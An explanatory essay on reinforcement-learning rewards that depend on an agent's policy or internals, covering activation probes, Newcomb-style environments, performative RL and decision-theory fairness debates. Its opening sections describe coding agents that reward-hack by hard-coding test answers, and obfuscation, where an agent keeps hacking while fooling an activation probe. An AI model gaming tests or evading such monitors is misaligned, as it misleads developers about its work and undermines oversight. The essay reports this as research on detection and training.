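# Training environments whose payoffs depend on an agent's internals

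## What does it mean for a payoff to depend on an agent's internals?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Usually the reward depends only on what the agent did and what happened as a result. But it can also depend on the agent itself, such as what it would have done in another situation, or numbers that a developer reads out of its neural network while it works. Game theorists study a similar arrangement in which programs can read each other's code before playing, and economists study one in which an employer can check some of an applicant's traits before setting the pay.

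*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is heater on or heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy gives the probability of each action in every state. "Heater on below 70°F, off otherwise" is a policy, and it specifies an action for a room at minus 40 even if the room never gets that cold. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

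### A coding agent and its tests

The same terms apply to a language model that writes software. The state is the task description and the files the model has seen so far, and the action is the program it submits. Developers usually build these training environments from pairs of bug reports and fixes in public code repositories. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), each environment consists of an old snapshot of the code, the bug report, and some tests that fail on the snapshot and pass once the fix is in. The reward comes from running the tests on the model's final code. In some environments, the model can see some or all of the tests.

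Passing tests only approximates being correct. Suppose an agent must write a function that converts Roman numerals to ordinary numbers, and it can see three tests, which check that IV gives 4, XII gives 12 and XL gives 40. A program that works out the value from the letters will pass, but so will one that checks whether the input is one of those three strings and returns the matching number. The second program special-cases the tests, which is a form of reward hacking because it earns high reward without doing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of special-casing in real agents' code, such as branches on sample inputs, expected strings or local file paths. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports finding a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs.

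The agent is a neural network. Its weights are the numbers (billions of them in a language model) that training sets and that stay fixed while the model works. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular input, and they change with every word the model reads or writes. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a quantity called the loss. In reinforcement learning, developers construct the loss so that lowering it raises the expected reward. Many current models also write out text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In the Roman numeral case, the model might use this text to work through the subtraction rule or to note that only three inputs matter.

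A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, built probes for this kind of agent. They had Qwen3-8B, an open language model, attempt programming-contest problems with visible tests. Another language model labelled the attempts that took shortcuts by tampering with tests, hard-coding outputs or special-casing inputs, and they fitted the probes to these labels. One of the probes takes the activations h from two of the network's layers for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent writes, normalises them, and computes a weighted sum plus a constant, u = w·h + b. It then averages the eight highest values of u. A high average means the response probably contains a shortcut.

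An agent's internals are its weights, activations and trace, as opposed to its actions. A readout is any procedure that turns internals into a score, such as a probe, a second model that reads the trace, or inspection by a human.

### Four kinds of payoff

Write s for the situation, a for the action, π for the policy, h for the activations, c for the reasoning trace and θ for the weights. Whoever sets the payoff R (the developer who runs the training, a customer, another agent) can make it depend on four different things:

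- **R(s, a)**, the action. The payer runs the tests on the Roman numeral program and pays if they pass. The payer has to see the task and the program, nothing else.
- **R(s, a, π)**, the action and the policy. The payer also gives copies of the agent twenty unrelated tasks, and pays less for the Roman numeral program if the copies special-case the tests there. The payer needs a copy to run, or the agent's code, or a long record of its conduct.
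- **R(s, a, m(h, c))**, the action and a readout m of the activations or the trace. The payer runs the tests and subtracts a penalty in proportion to the probe's score. For that the payer has to record activations, or the trace, while the agent works.
- **R(θ)**, the weights directly. The payer subtracts the sum of the squared weights, for instance. No task need ever come up, but the payer must hold the weights.

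The second form follows *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which lets both the reward and the next state depend on the policy. The paper names these problems after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box according to the choice it expects the player to make.

With a reward function R(s, a, π), the reward for the same action in the same situation changes with the rest of the policy. This differs from the ordinary dependence of expected reward on the policy, which is present in every reinforcement learning problem because the policy determines how often each action occurs.

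A payoff based on hidden tests is still R(s, a), though it can also be mistaken for one that depends on the agent's internals. Zhao and colleagues score each program on visible tests that check features one at a time and on held-out tests that combine them, and they use the gap between the two pass rates to measure reward hacking. A lookup table will do badly on the held-out tests, but these tests only examine the program more carefully, and the program is the action. Two agents that submit the same program get the same score, even if they would behave differently later.

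Policy-dependent payoffs are less exotic than the Newcomb connection suggests. When developers train a language model on human preferences, they start from an existing model and usually want the result to stay near it. The most common way, according to Lambert, is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model's policy, KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Two models can give the same answer to the same prompt and still receive different penalties if one assigned that answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The penalty depends only on those probabilities, not on anything deeper in the network.

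An environment can learn about an agent's policy by simulating the agent. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, considers environments that can do this and react to what the agent would hypothetically do. Bell and colleagues point out that having the agent's source code may not be enough to extract exact action probabilities, but that an environment with the code can always estimate them by running the agent many times. Because a policy covers every situation, this sampling reveals only the part of the policy that the environment tests.

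Auditors sort access to a model into levels that roughly match these requirements. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending queries and observing outputs), grey-box access (limited access to things like activations and output probabilities) and white-box access (weights, activations and gradients). Black-box access is enough for the first payoff, and for a sampled version of the second if the payer can query freely. A penalty on activations needs at least grey-box access. A developer training its own model has all of this access, but most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

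### One function, two networks

The second and third payoffs can look as if they differ only in how the payer measures the agent. If the payer knew what the agent would do in every possible situation, a probe might seem to add nothing.

Two small networks can have different internals and still give the same output on every input. Each takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs their sum. Network A copies the inputs into its hidden layer (the layer between input and output), so its hidden activations are x₁ and x₂, and then adds them. Network B's hidden activations are x₁ − 3x₂ and x₂, and it outputs the first plus four times the second, which is x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₂ = x₁ + x₂.

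Now feed both of them x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. Both output 4. A probe that reads the first hidden activation gives 3 for network A and 0 for network B. A payoff with a penalty on that score treats them differently. No payoff on the action can, and no payoff on the policy can either, even with unlimited testing. (A payoff on the weights can: the squared weights sum to 4 in A and to 28 in B.)

The general recipe is a change of basis. If the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ and the second multiplies the result by W₂, pick any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The product, and so the output, stays as it was:

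(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

while the hidden activations go from h to Qh. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much freedom this leaves in two-layer linear networks. The answer is nearly complete freedom. They exhibit a network that solves its task perfectly while its hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. They also show that the freedom mostly disappears if one demands the smallest possible sum of squared weights, which leaves only rotations and reflections of the hidden layer. So a payoff on the weights can settle a good deal about a network's activations without changing its outputs on the training data at all.

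Real networks are not linear, so fewer changes to their weights leave their function the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu, lists the changes that still do. If the hidden units set negative values to zero, as they do in many networks, one can reorder the units or rescale each of them by a positive factor, but an arbitrary Q no longer works. Language models keep a larger symmetry. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared vector, the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes how one can rotate this vector without changing the model's function, provided the same rotation is applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to it. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to run language models with four-bit numbers. A rotated copy of Qwen3-8B would write the same programs with the same probabilities, up to rounding, but the probe that Jiang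 and colleagues fitted to the original would in general give it different scores.

One could fairly object that a rotation is only a relabelling. In the small example, someone who knew about the change could read "first activation plus three times the second" from network B and recover exactly what the old probe read from network A. A payoff whose probe was refitted for every new network would be unaffected by this sort of change.

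But networks with the same function can differ by more than labels. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a network whose four units feed back into one another with a chain that passes the signal along once. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two steps later gets identical statistics from both, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials. Trained networks with different internals rarely compute exactly the same function, but it is not rare for them to come close. He, Wu and colleagues also report two training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed and reached 99% and 97% accuracy on the same task. One run carried the answer in a single attention head (a component that moves information between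 positions in the text), and the other carried it in five.

A payoff is policy-dependent if it depends on what the agent would do elsewhere and is the same for any two agents with the same policy. It is implementation-dependent if it can differ between two such agents. Developers train with both kinds. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as cues that elicit flattery. One trains the model to produce the same output with and without the cue, and the other trains it to have the same activations. A model could meet the first objective perfectly while its activations on the two prompts still differed.

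### Reasoning traces and reward models

A reasoning trace can count as behavior or as part of the agent's internals, depending on how the action is defined. If the action is everything the model writes, grading the trace is just R(s, a). If the action is only the program, two agents can submit the same programs with the same probabilities after quite different traces, and a payoff based on the trace distinguishes them. The access levels above have the same ambiguity, since *Expanding External Access* classifies viewing reasoning traces as black-box access.

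The trace is more than an output because the model goes on to use it. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next one, and the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models using the text as an external memory for intermediate results. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) separates traces that take part in the computation from traces that rationalise an answer after the fact, and notes that a trace can leave out factors that clearly influenced the answer. Calling the trace an internal means choosing the second reading, in which a policy gives the probabilities of programs and not of the text that precedes them. Even then, the trace is a different sort of internal from an activation, because rotating the residual stream changes the activations but not the words of the trace.

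Reward models cause a different confusion. Most preference training uses a reward model, which is a language model that predicts how much people would like a response. As Lambert explains, it typically ends in a small linear layer on top of the last hidden activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, treats this layer as a single row of weights that produces one number. That number is w·h, the same formula a probe uses. Does the payoff in ordinary preference training therefore already depend on an agent's internals?

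A reward computed from a reward model's activations does not depend on the agent's internals. The reward model scores the agent's text, so two agents that write the same text get the same score. Even a reward from a probe may not depend on the agent's internals. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a model for correcting its own factual errors, but during training the probes read a frozen copy of the original model, not the model being trained. By contrast, the probe in Jiang and colleagues' set-up reads the internal states of the agent that is writing the code, so their penalty is implementation-dependent.

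### Two questions

Suppose the developer of the Roman numeral agent now subtracts the probe's score from the reward. The agent can earn the full reward by writing a general program, or by special-casing the tests as before but with activations that score low, a change known as obfuscation. One question is therefore what kinds of agents such payoffs produce, and what determines this.

The other question is when a payer may legitimately base a payoff on an agent's internals. The rotated copy of Qwen3-8B does the same work as the original but could earn less, which seems unfair in a way that penalising a program for failing its tests does not. But three tests are very little evidence that a program works, and a developer who wants one that handles every Roman numeral has good reason to care how the agent arrived at it. "Legitimate" also has more than one meaning. A payoff might be a poor test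 of how well an agent makes decisions and still be a good training tool, or it might produce the right behaviour today but make a probe untrustworthy afterwards.

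## What do learning agents do when the environment reacts to their policy?

Suppose a company wants to know whether its self-driving cars should drive carefully or aggressively. Each morning it flips a coin to choose that day's style. Other drivers can't tell which style a car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving does better because the reduction in accidents outweighs the longer trips. The company then makes every car careful. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Trips get much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial compared two actions under one policy, the daily coin flip, and its result no longer applied once the policy changed.

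Bell and colleagues use a case like this to introduce Newcomblike decision processes, in which the transitions T(s, a, π) and rewards R(s, a, s′, π) both depend on the policy π, and s′ is the next state. Without π, they would define a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Both functions have values even for actions that π never takes, so we can ask what a car with a careful policy would gain by driving aggressively just once.

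### Newcomb's problem

In the original puzzle, a player sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

Bell and colleagues turn this into a process with one state and smaller sums. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The transparent box always holds 5. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average, two-boxing pays 5 + 10p, and the policy as a whole earns

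p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 in every row, but the best policy is to always one-box.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the player's policy. In most versions, the predictor guesses the player's actual choice with some fixed accuracy, and the player can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can model those versions. The reward then depends only on the action, and a standard learner would learn that one-boxing gives more reward. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because an AI system can act pseudo-randomly while someone with its source code can still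 predict the probabilities.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms are value-based, meaning they keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step the agent moves the estimate towards what it received, and it mostly picks actions with high estimates while sometimes trying the others. If such an agent starts at p = 0.5, its estimate for one-boxing moves towards 5 and its estimate for two-boxing towards 10, so it two-boxes more often. Once p has fallen to 0.2, the estimates move towards 2 and 7. Both options have got worse because the agent's own shift towards two-boxing is emptying the box, but the estimates don't record that cause. Two-boxing is still ahead by 5, so p keeps falling until the agent nearly always two-boxes and earns about 5.

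### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action, given that the agent follows that policy. Formally, π is ratifiable if π(a | s) > 0 only for actions a that maximise q_π(a | s), the true expected future reward of taking a in state s while following π. Philosophers had already proposed a similar condition as a test of rational decisions, and whether it is a good test is still disputed. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable because an agent with that policy would get 15 by two-boxing but only 10 by one-boxing.

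Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, under two conditions. In the limit the agent must choose the actions with the highest estimated values, and if its policy converges, its estimates must converge to the true values under that policy. If the policy converged while the agent still took an action that was worse than another, the better action would eventually have the higher estimate and the agent would shift towards it, so the policy would not have converged. Q-learning and two related algorithms meet the second condition if the process is continuous (small changes in the policy cause only small changes in rewards and transitions), the agent stores its estimates in a table and updates them with suitable learning rates, and it keeps trying every action forever.

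An agent that stops exploring only has to satisfy a weaker condition, which is that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. So an agent could settle on one-boxing and earn the full 10 because it never finds out what two-boxing would now earn, but this outcome can't be relied on. Bell and colleagues also construct a two-action process where the best policy fails even the weaker condition. Both actions incur a penalty of 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of the first action, and the first action earns 1 extra. The best policy sets p to 0.505, because the added penalty for going higher would outweigh the extra reward. But a learner at that point finds that the first action earns more than the second, so it moves away from the best policy.

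The ratifiable policy is sometimes also the best one, and some environments have several ratifiable policies. If an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent with the same policy, and the reward is 2 for matching on a and 1 for matching on b, then always playing a, always playing b, and playing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. In symmetric games like this, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, meaning that neither player could gain by changing its strategy alone.

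Mutual defection is the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so a learner that plays against its own copies should learn to defect. In August 2026 a LessWrong post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, reported that this happened to Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI's language model. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. The training procedure sampled 16 attempts at each prompt and graded each attempt by its average score against the others. If a fraction c of the copies cooperate, cooperating scores 2c − 1, defecting scores 2c, and the policy averages c. Defecting therefore always scores 1 more than cooperating, but a policy that defects more often has a lower average, as in Newcomb's problem. The model learned to defect within 70 training steps.

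The change also appeared outside the games. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as correct. This theory judges an act only by what it causes, and it recommends two-boxing. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes toward decision theories, 24 answers moved from the rival evidential theory to the causal one, and 2 moved the other way. The experimenters chose a very simple environment to make the effect easy to find, and they think the pressure may be much weaker in realistic multi-agent training.

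A different grading rule could reverse the incentive. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer, and shows that when the overseer scores acts by their expected value, the overseer's decision theory can affect what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who scores the choice without looking in the box, and reasons that one-boxers usually find the money, would reward the agent for one-boxing.

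### When learning never settles

In Death in Damascus, a traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and dies if Death is in the same city the next day. Death has already picked a city by predicting the traveller's policy. Bell and colleagues set the reward at 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and have Death go to each city with the same probability as the traveller. If the traveller stays with probability d, the expected reward is 10(1 − d) for staying, 10d for fleeing, and 20d(1 − d) for the policy as a whole. The best policy is an even coin flip, which has an expected reward of 5. It is also the only ratifiable policy, so in this case the theorem doesn't rule out learning the best policy.

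Whether an agent can learn to choose each city with equal probability depends on how it explores. An ε-greedy agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it tries something else. It can never give both cities equal probability, so it can't converge to any policy here. Its long-run record might still look fine, because it might spend half its days in each city. But on any given day its policy is nearly deterministic, so Death nearly always waits in the city it chooses, and its average reward goes to 0 as ε shrinks. Counting how often an agent takes each action can therefore be quite misleading about its policy.

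A softmax agent does better. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where the temperature β starts high and falls over time, so it can keep mixing actions when their estimated values are close. Bell and colleagues tested this in a version where going to Aleppo pays 5 even if Death is there too. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They set the temperature at step n to n^−α and ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for each α. The agent converged reliably as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

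By a fixed-point theorem, every continuous Newcomblike process has at least one ratifiable policy, but a softmax agent that cools slowly doesn't always converge to one. The Repellor Problem has three actions arranged in a cycle. Each action pays the probability that the agent plays the next one, plus a bonus that applies near an even mix and grows with the action's own probability. The even mix is the only ratifiable policy. But if an agent close to it slightly favours one action, that action pays more and the agent favours it further. Bell and colleagues prove that in this problem the policy of a slowly cooling softmax agent almost surely never converges.

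One seemingly less contrived case is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the agent's own probabilities, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. In simulations, an ε-greedy agent cycled between the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that even the long-run frequencies of its moves never settle, but they couldn't prove it.

A ratifiable policy may not exist if the environment doesn't respond continuously to the policy. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the traveller's policy is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if both are equally likely. Every policy then gives at least half its probability to the city where Death is waiting, even though the traveller would be better off in the other one.

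### Environments that simulate the agent

Alexander and colleagues take the idea further with extended environments. A Newcomblike process can respond only to the agent's current policy, but an extended environment can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do after any history, including one that could never happen. In one of their examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it would take action a just after taking action b, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes a receives 1. A second agent, which takes a unless it has already taken b, in which case it repeats b, receives 0, even though the two behave identically in every ordinary environment because neither ever takes b.

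The computable environments of Alexander and colleagues can run the agent's program, but they must respond in the same way to any two programs that compute the same agent (the same function from histories to actions). Payoffs therefore depend on the agent's policy and not on its implementation, provided that the policy includes what the agent would do after impossible histories.

One of their own examples may not meet the condition. In it, the environment reads the agent's learning rate from its program, builds a copy with half that rate, and rewards the agent for acting as the copy would. But two programs could behave identically while storing different learning rates, and halving the stored number could change their behaviour in different ways. An agent that ignores everything and always does the same thing could even be written with or without a learning rate, since it would never use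 one. Alexander and colleagues say they are intentionally vague about what it means to change an agent's learning rate, but whether the example meets the condition depends on that meaning.

Their Tempting Button example needs no such trick. On each turn there is a 25% chance that the agent sees a button. If it does, it gets +1 for pushing and −1 for not pushing. If there is no button, the environment simulates what the agent would have done had there been one, and pays −1 if it would have pushed and +1 if not. The average rewards per turn are

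- always push: 0.25 · 1 − 0.75 · 1 = −0.5
- never push: −0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 1 = +0.5

When the button is there, pushing it gains 2 and brings no later penalty. So always pushing is the only ratifiable policy, and a value-learning agent should end up near −0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps with five random seeds each.

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn |
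|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

An agent that pushed at random half the time would average 0 and beat all four. The theorem about ratifiability doesn't cover A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly by following an estimated gradient of the reward. But that estimate normally leaves out how the rewards shift with the policy, so, unsurprisingly, they also learn to push. PPO's score matches that of an agent that pushes about three quarters of the time. These runs don't show whether the score would have kept falling with more training.

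Alexander and colleagues propose a modification called the reality check to help agents in extended environments. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken each action recorded in its history. If so, it acts as before. If not, it repeats its first action forever. Real histories always pass the check, so the modification doesn't change the agent's response to a given real history, only what a simulation of the agent shows.

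They tested the check by combining CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, with two of their extended environments. In one of these, the agent in effect has two identical joysticks, and it loses reward if it picks a different one than it would have picked if all its past rewards had been zero. They ran DQN and PPO with and without the check for 10,000 episodes, repeated ten times. The check significantly improved both algorithms in both environments.

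It is less clear that the check made the agents more self-reflective, as Alexander and colleagues interpret it. An agent that learns from rewards would soon have acted differently if all its rewards had been zero. The simulated history therefore fails the check, the simulated copy keeps repeating its first action, and the environment's rule becomes "choose the joystick you chose first", which is easy to learn. The change in the agent's hypothetical behaviour makes the environment simpler, and the agent never has to work out that it is being simulated.

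For the same reason, the check can't help with the Tempting Button. That environment's simulation changes only the latest observation, so every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken. The history passes the check, and the simulated copy still pushes the button.

A different fix gives the agent the missing information directly. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, consider computer game characters that can see the player but should usually pretend not to. The training environment computes what the character would have done if the player were invisible and penalizes it for acting differently. A guard trained this way might ignore a player until they get close to the treasure. Alexander and Pedersen propose giving the character this hypothetical action as an extra input, which makes the penalty close to an ordinary reward for matching a visible signal. They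 argue informally that this should make learning easier, but report no experiments.

### Learning the best policy instead

Other researchers have studied nearly the same problem under the name performative reinforcement learning. Their typical case is a recommender system whose users change their habits in response to it. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about. For a process with one state, being stable is the same as being ratifiable. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most once the environment's reaction is included.

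In their one-state example, action a gives a reward of ½ − εθ and action b gives ½ + εθ, where θ is the probability of a and ε is a small positive number. Always playing b is stable and yields ½ per step. Playing a with probability ¼ yields an average of ½ + ε/8, because increasing θ raises b's reward.

They study repeated retraining, in which a developer deploys a policy, waits for the environment to respond, finds the best policy for the new conditions, and deploys that. They prove that this converges to a policy that is stable for a slightly modified problem, if the environment responds smoothly and the developer adds a strong enough regularisation term (a penalty that discourages extreme solutions). This guarantee helps a company that wants to stop retraining, but it doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where unregularised retraining would reach two-boxing in the first round and stay there.

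*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness requirement by letting the learner draw a policy at random at the start of each episode. This solves the version of Death in Damascus that had no ratifiable policy. The traveller can choose at random between a policy of staying slightly more than half the time and one of staying slightly less than half, and then no fixed alternative does noticeably better. The result is weaker with several states. A learner can always reach a mixture of policies that no small change would improve, but Mandal constructs an example where, for every mixture, some larger change would do better by a fixed margin. A stable mixture can also be a bad choice, since the only stable mixture in Newcomb's problem is to two-box.

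To reach the optimal policy, a learner must compare policies, each in the environment it produces. The algorithm in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) nudges the policy in opposite directions, measures what each version earns after the environment has reacted, and moves towards the better one. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing with probability 0.55 earns 7.75 and with probability 0.45 earns 7.25, so the learner would move towards one-boxing. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the optimum of a regularised problem in polynomial time. This guarantee again requires the environment to respond smoothly. The policy must also visit every state often enough, and the regularisation must be strong relative to the environment's reaction. The method is difficult to use in practice because every measurement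 needs a deployment. The car company would have to change how its fleet drives and wait for other drivers to notice, many times over.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, instead include the environment's reaction in the gradient that the learner follows. In their experiments, this earned clearly more reward than two algorithms that aim for stability. Their convergence guarantee is loose, though, because it only puts the result within about 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum, where γ is the discount factor. That gap equals the total discounted reward of an agent that receives 1 at every step.

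A third approach gives the agent a model of how the environment responds to its policy and has it calculate which policy to choose. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built agents of this kind for simple one-state problems. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several possible worlds, it picks the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those worlds is highest.

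In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the predictor has accuracy α. Always one-boxing earns 10α on average and always two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy at every accuracy they tested. It also chose the optimal policy in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

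These results don't conflict with the theorem about ratifiability, because the agent didn't learn anything. Aryal and colleagues gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy. With that information, an ordinary agent that computed the expected reward of each policy would make the same choices, so the agent succeeds in Newcomb's problem because it evaluates whole policies, and worst-case reasoning contributes little.

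The worst-case reasoning matters in their other experiments, where the environment doesn't respond to the policy. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm also sometimes subtracts 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent initially believed that 1% were, its median regret (the expected reward lost compared with the best policy) was 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. With the correct belief, the Bayesian agent also got 9.6. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

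## Is it fair to reward an agent for how it decides?

Agents that evaluate whole policies earn more in Newcomb's problem than agents that compare actions. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this makes them better at deciding. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) argued that it does not. They held that taking both boxes is rational, and that the problem shows only that irrational people will get rich if a good predictor pays them for being irrational.

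Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, takes the same side. The title is the one-boxers' taunt, which asks why two-boxers, if they are so smart, leave with thousands while one-boxers leave with millions. Lewis answers that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. He says the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since it put the money in place before anyone did anything irrational.

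But Lewis doesn't think this answer should convince a one-boxer. The one-boxers he has in mind follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. With these sums, taking one box is better news whenever it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. Suppose the predictor instead announces that it will leave a million only for people who choose irrationally by the evidential standard. If taking one box were irrational, then taking it would be strong evidence of a million, which would make it rational. The same goes for taking both boxes, so the predictor can't do what it announced. Evidential theorists can therefore consistently deny that anyone who knows the rules gets rich by choosing irrationally, while causal theorists insist that this happens in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis calls the result a standoff.

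Evidential theorists face a similar taunt. *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe complains that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her, and then brings up a version in which both boxes are transparent. Evidential theory recommends taking both boxes there, because the player can already see whether the million is present. Its followers therefore nearly always find the million missing, and someone who would leave the visible $1,000 behind does better.

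### A test for fair problems

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a third theory. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. An accurate predictor has in effect worked out the same function, so the agent supposes that the prediction would change with its choice. The agent therefore takes one box, even if both are transparent.

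They accept that some problems do reward bad reasoning. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. This is a terrible rule in general, but it does very well if a reliable predictor pays the people who follow it and punishes everyone else. They argue that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only to what the player will choose. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, including what it would have done had things gone differently. A fair payoff can therefore depend on the agent's policy, but not on how the agent implements it.

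Suppose an agent must choose between a box called Amber and a box called Blue. If a predictor pays $1,000,000 to every agent it expects to choose Amber, a functional decision theorist will choose Amber and get the money. But if the predictor pays only agents that choose by alphabetical order, the same agent gets nothing whichever box it chooses, because it uses the wrong algorithm.

This is also why no decision theory can get the highest payoff in every problem. For any theory T, someone can set up a problem that pays $1,000,000 to every agent that doesn't run T, even one that picks options alphabetically. An agent running T gets nothing whatever it does. This isn't evidence about whether T chooses well, because its choices don't affect the payoff.

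Lewis's argument doesn't rule out problems that reward an agent for how it decides. His predictor paid for a particular choice, and announcing the payment made that choice rational by the evidential standard. A scanner that withholds money from everyone who reasons evidentially can ignore what they choose, so announcing this rule creates no contradiction.

### Objections to the test

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there is no neutral definition of fairness on which functional decision theory always does best. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the player can't control.

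Both descriptions seem accurate. Before the predictor fills the box, the player's policy determines the payoff. Afterwards, the player's action and the contents of the box determine it. The problem counts as fair only from the earlier point of view, which is the natural one for someone deciding what kind of agent to build. A player standing in front of the boxes may reasonably think they are answering a different question.

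MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, presses this point with a more extreme example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because it predicted the agent would take Right. If it had predicted Left, it would not have put a bomb there. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because agents who do so almost never find a bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must tell an agent who is certain of the outcomes to pick the better one, which here means paying $100 to take Right.

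The decision theorist Abram Demski replied that we should judge a policy by its expected value before the agent learns which situation it is in. A policy of taking Left then carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking Right always loses $100. Left is better unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to the agent. Demski adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents predictably end up in it. On this view, the note about the bomb describes a very rare branch of a larger problem, and the agent should choose the policy that does best across all the branches.

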